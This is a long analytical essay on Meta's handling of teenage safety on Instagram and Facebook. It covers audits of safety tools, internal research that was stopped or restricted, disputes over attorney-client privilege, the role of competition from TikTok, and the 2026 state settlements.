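The testers started from a list of 53 tools on Meta's website. They left out four not mainly about safety and two that their method could not test. For the other 47, they set up accounts, used them as a curious teenager, a supervising parent, or an adult or teenager with bad intentions would, and recorded what happened on iPhones. They graded a tool red if it no longer existed or if someone could get around it in under three minutes, yellow if it worked with serious limitations, and green if it worked as Meta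 described.

Of the 47 tools, 30 (64%) were red, nine were yellow and eight were green. In March an adult could still message a teenager who did not follow them, four years after Facebook announced that this was impossible. Meta appears to have fixed that fault before the second round, but others remained. A filter for offensive words let an abusive message through without a warning. Instagram encouraged teenagers to follow adults they did not know, and those adults could then message any teenager who did. Teenagers also had no quick way to report a sexual advance.

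Meta called the results erroneous and misleading, according to tech360.tv's *Instagram Teen Safety Features Found Flawed, Report Says*, and accused the report's authors of misrepresenting its work on teen safety, according to MarketBeat. There are fair grounds for some of this criticism. Campaign groups that want stricter laws helped to produce the report, although the university group did not write the section that calls for legislation. The grading was also strict, since a tool that reduced harm without preventing it could get no better than yellow.

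The list of tools also makes the headline figure look worse, because it was compiled from announcements going back years and nine of the red tools seem to have been discontinued. Without them, 21 of 38 tools (55%) were red, which is still a poor result, and Meta had not told parents on its page which tools were gone. But a count of tools gives a minor feature the same weight as the rule against messages from strangers. The study is good evidence that particular protections failed, but it is weak evidence about how safe the average teenager is because, as the testers acknowledged, their method could not measure how often teenagers come to harm.

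A wider audit in 2026 had similar results. The Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* reports that 51 of the 86 child-safety features tested on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube failed. Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* adds that at least half of the features failed on every platform. This audit used a different standard, under which a tool could fail merely by being hard to find in the settings. Still, the results suggest that weak safety tools are not peculiar to Meta.

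### The case for Meta

Some of Meta's protections worked. Eight tools passed a demanding test, and all teenagers' accounts are now private by default, with notifications muted at night. Meta also ran an expensive experiment on likes that no law required, and outsiders could not have learned the result without its data.

Some of the protections had real drawbacks for users. In the Daisy tests, one participant used like counts to decide whether a meme was worth reading, and another wanted to know how popular a new skateboarding video had become. A private account makes it harder for a teenage musician or athlete to find an audience. Filters are a form of expression, and a company that removed every form of expression some experts consider unhealthy would take away a lot that people enjoy harmlessly. A fall in engagement can mean that users have lost something they value, so a company that considers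 growth forecasts is not necessarily acting out of greed alone.

Making accounts private by default answers much of this argument. A teenager who wants an audience can switch to a public account, but a child who has never opened the settings menu is unlikely to know that she needs protection. The users Facebook interviewed in 2019 asked for private accounts, which supported the researcher. The argument is harder to answer for filters because users can't opt out of a ban.

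Meta's argument that the benefits were uncertain is stronger. Project Daisy did not change overall well-being, and AEI writes that likes and filters only "ostensibly harm some teens' sense of their self-worth". One employee complained that the 2021 version of private accounts had badly hurt engagement among teenagers with "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics". If the employee was right, the growth team had reason to doubt the 5.4 million figure. But the company's usual safety figures missed most bad experiences, as Béjar had told Zuckerberg, and the 2021 version did not apply to existing accounts. A survey of unwanted contact before and after the change would have been a much better test.

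The doubt about benefits matters most for Project Daisy. If hiding everyone's likes would have done little for teenagers, executives gave up little by choosing the optional version, though that version was still cosmetic. The doubt matters less for making accounts private by default, which directly restricted the harm in question, contact from strangers. Facebook had enough evidence to launch that default in August 2020, and its delay left teenagers exposed for several more years.

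The court-ordered versions of these protections will be on by default, but nobody yet knows whether they will work. They will cover only the teenagers Meta recognises as under 18, and its earlier block on messages failed partly because the company could not tell who was under 18. The settlement requires better age checks and gives an independent auditor extensive access to Meta's information, so the auditor will be able to examine how many teenagers the protections miss.

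## Research that was stopped, withheld or restricted

When executives turned down a protection for teenagers, the research behind it usually stayed on file. In other cases, managers or lawyers stopped, withheld or restricted the research. Much of the evidence for this comes from *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*, a brief filed by the school districts suing Meta.

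### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Facebook's researchers designed a deactivation study, code-named Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen. Participants would give up Facebook and Instagram for a month. Surveys would measure well-being, political polarisation, news consumption and social contact, while Facebook's logs and data from participants' phones would record what they actually used. According to the districts' brief, the team considered the design much better than outside research and called it one of the company's first attempts to establish causation.

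A September 2020 presentation on the researchers' pilot study reported that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less. Facebook then ended the project. According to the brief, the company blamed the results on "the existing media narrative", meaning that participants had heard Facebook was bad for them and so expected to feel better without it.

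Some people inside the company doubted this explanation. Nick Clegg asked whether anyone could really claim that media coverage accounted for the whole effect. A researcher wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee worried that if Facebook didn't publish bad results and they leaked, it would look like a tobacco company hiding what it knew about cigarettes. That remark is the most quoted, but it is weak evidence of motive because it was a warning about what might happen and did not come from the person who stopped the study.

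Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, as Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports. In posts quoted by Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025), Stone wrote that the researchers ran the pilot to see whether their design overcame participants' expectations. He said it did not, because the people who felt better were those who already believed Facebook was bad for them.

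The problem he describes is real, since nobody can quit Facebook without knowing it. But these people may have felt better because they expected to, or because Facebook really was bad for them and they had already noticed. Asking participants about their beliefs cannot separate the two explanations. Facebook could have avoided this problem with an A/B test, for example by sending some users fewer notifications without telling them and then surveying everyone. The brief mentions no such follow-up to the pilot.

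Facebook did not withhold every result of this kind. Its employees also worked with outside academics on the much larger deactivation experiments of autumn 2020, which found small improvements in mood. Those results came out in 2025, under an arrangement that gave the academics the final say over what they published.

*Lawsuit alleges social media giants buried their own research* (Duffy, 2025) reports that the internal documents on Project Mercury were not public when the brief appeared and that CNN could not verify the quotations. Without the full data, a reader can't tell how many people took part in the pilot, whether the researchers assigned them at random, how many dropped out or how large the improvements were. The pilot tested a week away from Facebook, so it provides little evidence about teenagers on Instagram.

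The pilot pointed in the same direction as outside experiments, and Facebook ended the study without publishing the result. Stone's account would be convincing if the researchers had written down what would count as a failed pilot before they saw the data, but the districts' claim of suppression would be more likely if managers found the flaw only after an unwelcome result.

### How many users lose control

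Facebook's researchers also studied "problematic use". They counted people who said they very often or always lacked control over their use or felt guilty about it, and that it harmed their sleep, relationships, parenting or productivity. When one researcher asked whether to call this addiction, a colleague replied, "we would never want to say that!" Caution was also scientifically justified, because a few survey answers cannot diagnose an addiction.

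The table gives the results of four large studies as the brief reports them. In the two 2023 studies, "low attentiveness" means people used an app out of habit or without intending to, and "low capability" means they found it hard to control their use.

| Study | Participants | Result | What Meta published, according to the districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US survey, 2018 | 20,000 Facebook users | 3.1% severe and 55% mild problematic use | 3.1%, as an upper bound |
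| Multinational survey, 2019 | 42,000 people | 12.5% problematic use | Nothing |
| MYST, 2023 | 4,000 US teenagers | 37% low attentiveness and 28% low capability on Instagram | Nothing |
| Survey in 12 countries, 2023 | 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers | Nearly 40% of teenagers with low attentiveness and 20% with low capability on Instagram | Nothing |

Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, received both figures from the 2018 survey. The company's published paper estimated "as an upper bound" that 3.1% of US users experienced problematic use. The districts call this estimate false, which is only partly fair. If problematic use means severe problems, the researchers did find 3.1%. But "upper bound" suggests that the true share is probably lower, and the same survey had put more than half of users in a milder group.

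In 2019 the researchers rewrote their questions to follow the format of mental health assessments and got a figure of 12.5%, four times the published 3.1%. Another 11% reported frequent harm to their lives but only sometimes lacked control. The higher figure does not refute the lower one, because the questions and the countries were different. The brief also does not establish that anyone had the higher figure when the paper appeared. But Meta then had a newer and larger study, and it left the lower figure as its public estimate. This was selective publication, though the documents quoted do not prove why the company did it.

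The districts make a similar complaint about self-harm. Meta publicly reported that content breaking its rules on suicide and self-injury made up no more than 0.05% of views, while in the 2021 survey of bad experiences 6.7% of users said they had seen self-harm or threats of it on Instagram in the past week. These figures are compatible, because if one view in 2,000 is of such content and those views are spread evenly, someone who sees 140 posts in a week has about a 7% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9995^140). The share of views is a legitimate measure of moderation, but parents would learn much more from the share of users.

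In a work plan from around the end of 2019, a senior Instagram researcher wrote that the product "exploits weaknesses in the human psychology" and recommended warning users about its effects and giving them more control. According to the brief, Meta did not follow the recommendation to warn users.

MYST, short for Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends, followed teenagers over a school year. It began in 2023 after what an internal document called a "senior leadership-level legal escalation". One employee disliked the acronym because it would make the study sound more interesting "when/if it leaks". ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* (2026) reports that Meta ran the study with the University of Chicago and that details came out at the Los Angeles trial in early 2026. The study found that teenagers who had been through stressful events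 were less able to regulate their social media use.

The study found no association between parental supervision and how well teenagers controlled their use. This does not prove that supervision is ineffective. Parents may supervise a child more closely because she is already struggling, which could hide a real benefit. The finding still mattered to Meta, which often pointed to supervision tools when critics asked how it protected teenagers. Only 0.38% of young Instagram users were enrolled in them between November 2023 and March 2025, so even perfect tools could have done little for most teenagers.

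In August 2026 a senior data analyst gave a Tennessee jury Meta's general argument for keeping such studies private, which is that the 2021 leak had shown how research would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented" (Law360, *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). People did widely misread the "one in three" slide, because they saw it without the method. Facebook could have reduced that risk by publishing the full study first.

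### The annotated slides and the answers to Congress

Facebook's published comments on the leaked slides angered the employees who had done the research. The districts quote messages and testimony in which the employee who wrote the 2019 surveys of bad experiences said the company was "making us sound incompetent". The employee who wrote the survey of 2,503 teenagers objected that a comment describing part of the work as possible speculation by researchers made the findings sound like guesses. Another employee understood why Facebook had to dispute the claim about causes in public but asked why it was so hard, even internally, "to take responsibility".

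Many of the comments were correct, including those on the percentages that left out part of the sample. Facebook also showed the original slides, so readers could judge for themselves. The annotation is therefore a poor example of suppression. Facebook was at fault in its emphasis, because executives had used this research for two years and the company explained the research's weaknesses at length only when outsiders could read it.

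Facebook's answers to the Senate in December 2020 are harder to defend. Senators had asked whether the company was able to determine if increased use among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression, and then asked the same about anxiety. Facebook answered "No" to both questions.

The districts call Facebook's answer a lie, citing the Project Mercury pilot and the 2019 research in which teenagers blamed Instagram for their anxiety. Neither measured a correlation between use and depression among teenage girls, so Facebook could say it had not established one. But the senators had asked what it was able to determine. Facebook had matched 20,000 survey answers to records of use in 2018 and could have done the same for girls. Also in December 2020, a company economist wrote in an internal study that higher Facebook use "is correlated with worse psychological states". The economist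 was describing users in general, but Facebook would have mentioned this if it had answered candidly. "No" was at best a narrow reading of the question, and it left senators with a false idea of what the company could find out.

Zuckerberg acknowledged in his deposition that he had told Congress three times he did not give his teams goals to increase the time people spent on the company's platforms. The brief quotes a 2014 goal to raise time spent by 5% in half a year and a 2016 goal of 12%. Those goals could be consistent with his testimony if he meant only the company's practice when he testified. His testimony is harder to reconcile with a document that, according to the districts, set targets for Instagram of 40 minutes per daily user in 2023 and 46 minutes in 2026.

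### Research on children in virtual reality

In 2025 six current and former Meta employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had blocked or reshaped safety research, much of it about virtual-reality headsets. Two of them testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. One of the two, Jason Sattizahn, who had worked at Meta for more than six years, answered senators' further questions in writing in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*. He said that lawyers reviewed every stage of research on subjects such as harm to children. He said they told him some studies were too "risky" because of what Meta would learn from them, ruled out certain analyses and limited which colleagues could see the findings. With rare exceptions, he wrote, they edited the results of every report he published internally after Haugen's leak.

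Cayce Savage, the other witness, had led research on young users of the headsets. She testified that she could not say what share of children were harmed in virtual reality, because Meta had not allowed her to study it.

Meta denied that its lawyers edited results and said it had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn replied that the whistleblowers had carried out many of those studies themselves, under the restrictions they were complaining about. The total also does not show whether Meta blocked particular studies, such as a count of how many children strangers approach.

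The most serious allegation is that Meta deleted what a family had told researchers about sexual harm to a child under 13. Meta said privacy rules require it to delete information collected from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. Sattizahn answered that the researchers had not interviewed the child or recorded identifying details, and that the mother had consented. If he is right, those rules did not require the deletion. Nobody can now check his account against the deleted record, so the case depends on witnesses and any surviving paperwork.

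Meta had a reason not to want to know its users' ages precisely. US law places duties on a company that knows it is collecting data from children under 13, and removing those children would have reduced its number of users. One senator, citing the whistleblowers' documents, said that 80% to 90% of users in some virtual rooms were under ten, although Meta intends the headsets for people aged ten and over. The figure applies only to particular rooms, but it suggests that Meta needed to answer the question Savage was asking.

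### Lawyers' advice to researchers

Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep its requests for legal advice, and the replies, out of court. It does not protect advice a client uses to commit a crime or fraud, and some courts extend this exception to similar misconduct. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams applied the exception to four documents containing messages Meta researchers exchanged from November 2022 to July 2023. Meta had handed over the documents in a lawsuit by the District of Columbia and then demanded them back.

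The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes four documents. In two of them, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove the parts of a study that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation for executives on the harmful content that teenagers saw. Judge Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had followed the advice to obscure its liability. Probable cause is a low standard, and she expressly did not decide whether Meta had done so.

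Meta said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Curley (2026) reports in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* that Williams refused to reconsider and accused the company of "sleight of hand". But two California courts examined the same four documents that January and reached the opposite conclusion.

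Berman (2026) explains the federal court's reasoning in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*. Three of the four documents concerned MYST. In two of them, researchers discussed changing the wording of the study proposal, but the wording stayed the same, and Meta had given the plaintiffs seven versions of the study. The third described discussions with lawyers about redesigning the study, but no instruction to alter evidence. The presentation in the fourth document did change, but Meta had kept the earlier versions, and the court ordered it to produce them. The court found that Meta had destroyed no evidence, because comparing the versions would show what had changed.

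Business groups supported Meta when it appealed in Washington. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) argues that lawyers routinely check drafts for careless wording, such as one employee's speculation presented as the company's conclusion, and that companies will stop asking for legal advice if courts can expose it. The Court of Appeals left Williams's orders in place in July 2026. It said it could intervene only if the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled out her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), so its decision did not fully endorse that conclusion.

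The business groups are right that a lawyer may properly correct a slide that overstates a result. That does not justify removing an accurate finding because an investigator might use it, and the advice Williams described sounds more like that kind of removal. The California rulings were about whether evidence survived for the plaintiffs. They do not resolve this concern, because a company can keep every draft for the courts while its managers read only the last one.

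Something like this appears to have happened at Instagram. At a federal trial in August 2026, state lawyers said that in-house counsel had removed data from a presentation on teen safety before Mosseri saw it, to reduce "litigation exposure risk". He told the court that "this is all news to me", according to Law360's *'News To Me': Instagram CEO Unaware Its Attys Deleted Data*. If the states' account is accurate, in-house counsel withheld data from the executive best placed to act on it, which is closer to suppression than anything in the Project Mercury documents.

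Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge at that trial, took a narrower view of privilege than Meta wanted. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that she considers a lawyer's comments on ongoing research to be business advice, which is not protected. She declined to block all of Sattizahn's testimony about lawyers, though she doubted that research on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Facebook and Instagram. The Los Angeles court had held that lawyers' advice on the direction of future research is privileged as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Under that rule, a company can keep secret why its lawyers advised against a study, and if the study never began, there are no drafts to compare.

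### Outside researchers lose access

Outsiders who collect their own data can check some of a company's claims without seeing its internal studies. Researchers at New York University did this with the Ad Observatory. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political adverts Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why it had shown them each one. Facebook's public ad archive left out much of this information.

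In October 2020, Facebook told Laura Edelson and her colleagues to stop collecting data through their browser extension. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its other research tools. Facebook said they had collected data without permission and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The company had good reason to be strict after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's app had harvested millions of users' data. But a Commission official wrote to Zuckerberg that the settlement did not rule out exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension and said it did not collect users' own posts or information about their friends. Facebook's stated reason was therefore weak, although this does not prove that it acted because of what the team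 had found.

CrowdTangle, a tool Facebook had owned since 2016, showed how many likes, comments and shares public posts received. Journalists used it to publish lists of the most popular links on Facebook, and right-wing commentators often topped these lists. Executives objected that posts with many comments don't necessarily reach many people. The objection was sound, but only Facebook had full figures for views. The company broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021 and closed the tool in August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election.

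The Meta Content Library, which replaced CrowdTangle, includes view counts and comments that CrowdTangle lacked, so it is a better source for some academic work. However, researchers must apply for access through a university or non-profit, and most commercial newsrooms do not qualify. As a result, many of the journalists who had used CrowdTangle for reporting that embarrassed Meta lost access to the data.

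## How far competition explains the decisions

Facebook's managers often rejected protections because they expected to lose users, and a teenager who leaves one app usually has others on her phone. Competition may therefore explain much of what they did. On this view, a platform that reduces engagement when its rivals don't will lose users to them, so each company avoids fixes that all of them might accept together. If so, better managers would have made little difference, and the remedy is a rule for the whole industry. Such a rule may still help if this explanation is wrong, but the companies will resist it as hard as they resisted acting alone.

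### A game with two companies

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two video apps each earn 100 a year from teenagers and are considering blocking night-time use. A company that adopts the block loses 3 because teenagers spend less time on apps overall, but gains 5 from fewer lawsuits and more trust from parents. If only one company adopts it, that company also loses 6 to its rival.

| | B adopts the block | B does not |
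|---|---|---|
| A adopts the block | A earns 102, B earns 102 | A earns 96, B earns 106 |
| A does not | A earns 106, B earns 96 | A earns 100, B earns 100 |

If B doesn't adopt the block, A earns 100 without it and 96 with it. If B does adopt it, A earns 106 without it and 102 with it. A therefore earns more without the block in both cases, and so does B. As a result, neither adopts it and each earns 100, although each would earn 102 if both adopted it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A law requiring both companies to adopt the block would give each of them 102.

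Competition changes the decision only when the block's benefit exceeds its direct cost, but by less than a company would lose to its rival by adopting it alone. If the block brings in only 1 instead of 5, each company earns 98 when both adopt it, so both will oppose even a common rule, mainly because of the direct cost rather than competition. If only 1 moves to the rival instead of 6, a company that adopts the block alone earns 101 and has no reason to wait.

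A regulator can also change the outcome without binding both companies. In the original game, a penalty of more than 4 for refusing the block makes adopting it a company's better choice, whatever its rival does.

Attributing Meta's decisions to competition requires evidence that many users would have switched to its rivals, and that Meta would have accepted the protections if those rivals had done so too.

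### How readily users switch

The best evidence on users switching apps comes from an antitrust case. The Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook (now Meta) in 2020, claiming it had a monopoly on apps for keeping up with friends. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that Meta won by showing how much of users' time it lost to TikTok and YouTube.

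Meta's expert John List tracked how 6,000 people used their phones. For four weeks he paid a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, and they cut it by about two-thirds. Those paid to use Instagram less spent more of the freed time on YouTube than on any other app, followed by Facebook and TikTok. List divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of people's time before the payments. A ratio of 1 would mean that people had spread the freed time in proportion to their earlier use. The ratio was 2.7 for TikTok and 2.5 for YouTube, so people were using them as substitutes for Instagram.

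India's 2020 ban on TikTok shows the effect over a longer period. List compared India with a weighted average of other countries whose use of Meta's apps had followed the same pattern before the ban. Nine months later, time spent on Facebook had risen by over 60% in India but had not changed in the comparison group. Time on Instagram had risen by 150% in India and by about 25% in the comparison group. When TikTok went offline in the United States for half a day in January 2025, American teenagers doubled their time on Instagram.

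Meta had a strong incentive to stress competition in this case, and List was its witness. However, the Commission offered no measurements of switching to counter his, and Meta was already worried about TikTok before the lawsuit. In 2019 it blamed the app for almost a quarter of that year's loss in time spent on Instagram.

The bigger problem is that these tests removed an app entirely or paid people to avoid it. Hiding like counts is much less likely to make a teenager leave. When Facebook tested this on Instagram, time spent fell by 0.29%, or 29 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). TikTok and YouTube were available throughout the test, so that figure already includes any time that moved to them. It may be too low, because a short test misses people who would leave later when their friends did. The drop may also have seemed large to the people in charge, as Mosseri testified that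 "we fight for basis points".

When people spend less time on one Meta app, some of that time goes to another, as it did when people moved from Instagram to Facebook. Meta would therefore lose more time to other companies if a protection applied to both apps than if it applied to Instagram alone.

### What Meta did about TikTok

TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018. Meta's board learned that people used its apps 5% less than expected in the first half of 2020, partly because of TikTok, and that TikTok's growth would probably cost the company $3 billion in advertising revenue. Meta added Reels, its own feed of short videos, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021.

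Reels shows how much Meta would give up to keep its users. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, the company had to train a large AI model, redesign its video player and rebuild much of both apps. It spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024 alone. Reels also carried fewer adverts than the rest of the apps, and TikTok estimated that the change would cost Meta 6% of its advertising revenue in 2022.

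Hiding like counts had cost Meta about 1% of revenue in tests, and executives released it only as an optional setting. Yet Meta accepted a loss on Reels that a rival estimated at 6% of revenue. The comparison is rough, both because the 6% is a rival's estimate and because managers saw Reels as an investment that would earn the money back later, while they saw hiding like counts as a cost. Still, Meta could afford a loss several times larger than the one it avoided on like counts.

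With Reels, Meta also reversed its 2018 policy of favouring contact with friends over passive viewing, which Zuckerberg had called worse for people's well-being. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts. They spent most of their time on both apps watching videos, with Reels by strangers taking the largest share. This is the best example of competition pushing Meta towards something it had said was worse for people. Besides TikTok, the causes included faster mobile networks, better recommendation software and a shift towards sharing with friends in private messages. Meta might have moved towards video without TikTok, though probably more slowly.

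There is much less evidence that Meta would have accepted protections if its rivals had. The internal warning that restricting cosmetic surgery filters could send users elsewhere fits the competition argument well, but the forecasts that delayed private accounts fit it less well. The growth team expected to lose teenage users, some of whom might have moved to TikTok while others might have just used their phones less. Only the losses to rivals support the competition argument, because Meta would have lost the other users even under a rule that bound every company.

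### Whether rivals behaved differently

If competition was the main cause, TikTok, YouTube and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, should have made similar choices. They watched each other closely. TikTok told Australian regulators that its videos, Meta's Reels and YouTube's Shorts were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable". During the TikTok outage of January 2025, YouTube's analysts checked which app people opened in the five minutes after they tried to open TikTok.

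The school districts suing Meta also sued these three companies. *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* accuses each company of knowing about harms to young users, failing to take reasonable care and misleading the public. These are one side's accusations, but the Social Science Research Council's 2026 audit of child-safety features gives them some independent support, since at least half the features it tested failed on every platform. Weak protection therefore seems common in the industry, and Zuckerberg's personality or Meta's internal politics can't be the whole explanation.

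Competition may not explain these decisions, because all four companies also sell advertising and would have a reason to protect engagement even if no user ever switched to another app. A better comparison would be a social app that faces the same rivals but charges a fixed subscription, so it earns nothing extra when people use it longer. If that app also refused to limit teenagers' time, fear of rivals would be the more likely reason.

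### Other explanations

A company can also neglect safety because its users have nowhere else to go. Facebook had few rivals in Myanmar, yet it went years without enough Burmese-speaking reviewers. Hiring more would not have driven anyone to another app, so competition does not explain the neglect. In the Commission's case, the judge ruled on the market as it was in 2025 and accepted that apps for keeping up with friends may have been a separate market in 2020, when Facebook made many of the decisions about teenagers. The Commission's defeat therefore does not settle whether Facebook had close rivals in earlier years.

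Meta's treatment of advertising also suggests that it was protecting revenue as much as its position against TikTok. Facebook users in an experimental group who see no adverts spend 7% more time on the app than other users. Meta accepts that loss of engagement because adverts fund its business. It also estimated that showing teenagers 80% fewer adverts would increase their use of Facebook by 3%. If the effect is proportional, and similar on Instagram, about 8% fewer adverts would have made up for a 0.29% loss of teenagers' time. Executives who worried only about losing time to rivals could therefore have hidden the like counts and cut adverts slightly, but both changes would have reduced Meta's revenue.

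Facebook was already setting targets for how much time people spent on it in 2014, four years before TikTok reached the United States. It had other rivals then, but little evidence of how much they affected it. When YouTube went down in October 2018, time on Facebook rose by 7%, and an executive wrote that the company had long believed YouTube was taking its users' time but had been unable to prove it.

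Targets also help explain which side each team took. In August 2020 five teams wanted to make teenagers' accounts private, and only the growth team objected. All six teams faced the same competition from TikTok, but only the growth team had the job of adding users. Competition may still explain why leadership sided with the growth team, because use had fallen short of expectations that year.

When Zuckerberg vetoed the ban on cosmetic surgery filters, he called the concerns "paternalistic". He could have made that objection even if Instagram had no rivals. He controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so investors could not have dismissed him for accepting a small loss. This gave him more freedom to act alone than most chief executives in a competitive industry have.

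Facebook's policy head in India had political reasons for opposing a ban on the legislator T. Raja Singh. Removing one politician would hardly have changed how much time Indians spent on Facebook, so competition for users is a poor explanation for the opposition.

**Doubt about the evidence.** This explains part of the decision on like counts, but much less of the delay to private accounts.

Some protections that Meta did accept help separate these explanations. In 2018 Zuckerberg changed the feed even though he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, so the company was sometimes willing to give up users' time for what it considered a better product. In 2024 Meta made all teenagers' accounts private by default, which it had refused to do in 2020. Meanwhile, TikTok had become a much stronger rival, growing from 93 million monthly users in the United States in September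 2020 to more than 170 million by early 2025. If competition had been the deciding factor, Meta should have been even less willing to make this change in 2024 than in 2020.

Meta's legal risk had grown. Dozens of states sued it in October 2023, less than a year before it announced the new default. In the game, this is like adding a penalty for refusing the block. Reels had probably also won back some of the time lost to TikTok, so Meta may have felt safer by then. Even so, the reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that rivals made it impossible for Meta to act alone. Meta still had a choice, although competition gave it more to lose by adding protections and probably gave the growth team's forecasts more influence in 2020.

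### The settlement's conditional terms

State attorneys general took competition into account in their August 2026 settlement with Meta. Some of its terms become stricter if Meta's rivals accept comparable ones (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children*, 2026).

| Term | Meta alone | If rivals accept comparable terms |
|---|---|---|
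| Daily limit for under-18s | Two hours, for five years | One hour, for ten years |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., for ten years |
| Meta's payment to the states | $12.2 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

The conditional money comes to about $502 million a year for ten years, according to PPC Land. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that TikTok, YouTube and Snap must take on "substantively equivalent obligations" and comparable payments to trigger it. AEI lists only TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, as the agreement's "core industry members".

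Meta defends the condition in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) by arguing that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". The argument is partly about safety, because a girl who can't open Instagram at 1 a.m. gets no more sleep if she watches TikTok instead. Evidence from India and the 2025 outage suggests that many teenagers would do something like that. The argument is also about Meta's business, since AEI points out that applying the same rules to every company would reduce Meta's disadvantage. A common rule would address both concerns, so the states' insistence on a common rule doesn't show which concern persuaded them more.

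The terms fit the game in one respect, because Meta agreed to a stricter limit if its rivals were bound as well. But eight days after the trial began, it accepted a two-hour limit and the night-time block without any promise from its rivals. The states therefore got a substantial protection from one company without binding the whole industry. The extra $5 billion is not a reliable measure of what Meta would pay to have its rivals bound, because the states helped set the amount and Meta may have doubted that the condition would ever be met.

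Critics have focused on the incentives this gives the states. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls the conditional payment a "bounty" for imposing particular rules on Meta's competitors, and could find no precedent for it. The payment would add about 41% to the guaranteed sum, which gives the states a financial reason to copy Meta's terms even where a different remedy would suit YouTube or Snapchat better. Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, add that the arrangement could benefit Meta by putting its rivals under the same rules while leaving Meta's recommendation business largely intact. However, the states were already suing or investigating TikTok, Snap and YouTube. Fortune (2026) reported that Connecticut's attorney general told all three "You're next".

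One rival, TikTok, has since agreed to similar terms in one state. It settled with Alabama in September 2026, days before a trial was due to start. CNA's *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims* (2026) reports that teenagers there will get a two-hour daily limit, pauses after 15 minutes of use and stricter age checks. Keller found that some of the settlement's wording was identical to that of Meta's agreement.

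Part of TikTok's payment is also conditional, but on other states rather than other companies. Alabama receives $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough attorneys general settle with TikTok. Jones (2026) gives the required number as 40 in *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims*. This condition gives Alabama a reason to recruit other states to TikTok's deal, but it doesn't bind TikTok's competitors.

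TikTok's decision is also weak evidence that companies will act once their rivals do. In the game, a company still earns more by refusing the block after its rival has adopted it, unless it faces a penalty. TikTok agreed just before a trial and Meta agreed during one, so the threat of a verdict is the more likely reason in both cases. The Alabama agreement does not bind YouTube or Snap, and it covers TikTok's users in only one state, so it is far from meeting the condition for Meta's one-hour limit.

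## Leaks, lawsuits and their effect on research

The states built their case against Meta largely on the work of its own researchers. If other companies expect studies of harm to be shown to a jury, they may stop commissioning them, and both their managers and the public will know less about harm.

### From the leak to a lawsuit

The leak quickly led Facebook to pause Instagram Kids, a version of Instagram it was developing for children under 13. In May 2021, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 44 attorneys general had urged the company to abandon the project, but Facebook carried on. Mosseri paused it on 27 September, 13 days after the Journal's article on Instagram and teenage girls, and Meta has not launched it since.

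The leaked studies were mostly about teenagers, so they gave Facebook little new evidence about an app for younger children. Mosseri still defended the idea, arguing that children were already online and would be better off with an app designed for them. But parents and senators now knew about the research, which made it much harder to win their support for the project. Instagram Kids also had no users yet, so Facebook lost little by pausing it.

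Changes to the existing apps took far longer. State attorneys general opened a joint investigation in November 2021 and sued Meta in October 2023. In *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, Calvert (2026) sorts their claims into three groups: that Meta made deceptive statements about its platforms' risks, used features that induced compulsive use in minors, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, writes that the claims relied heavily on internal research and messages the states obtained through discovery.

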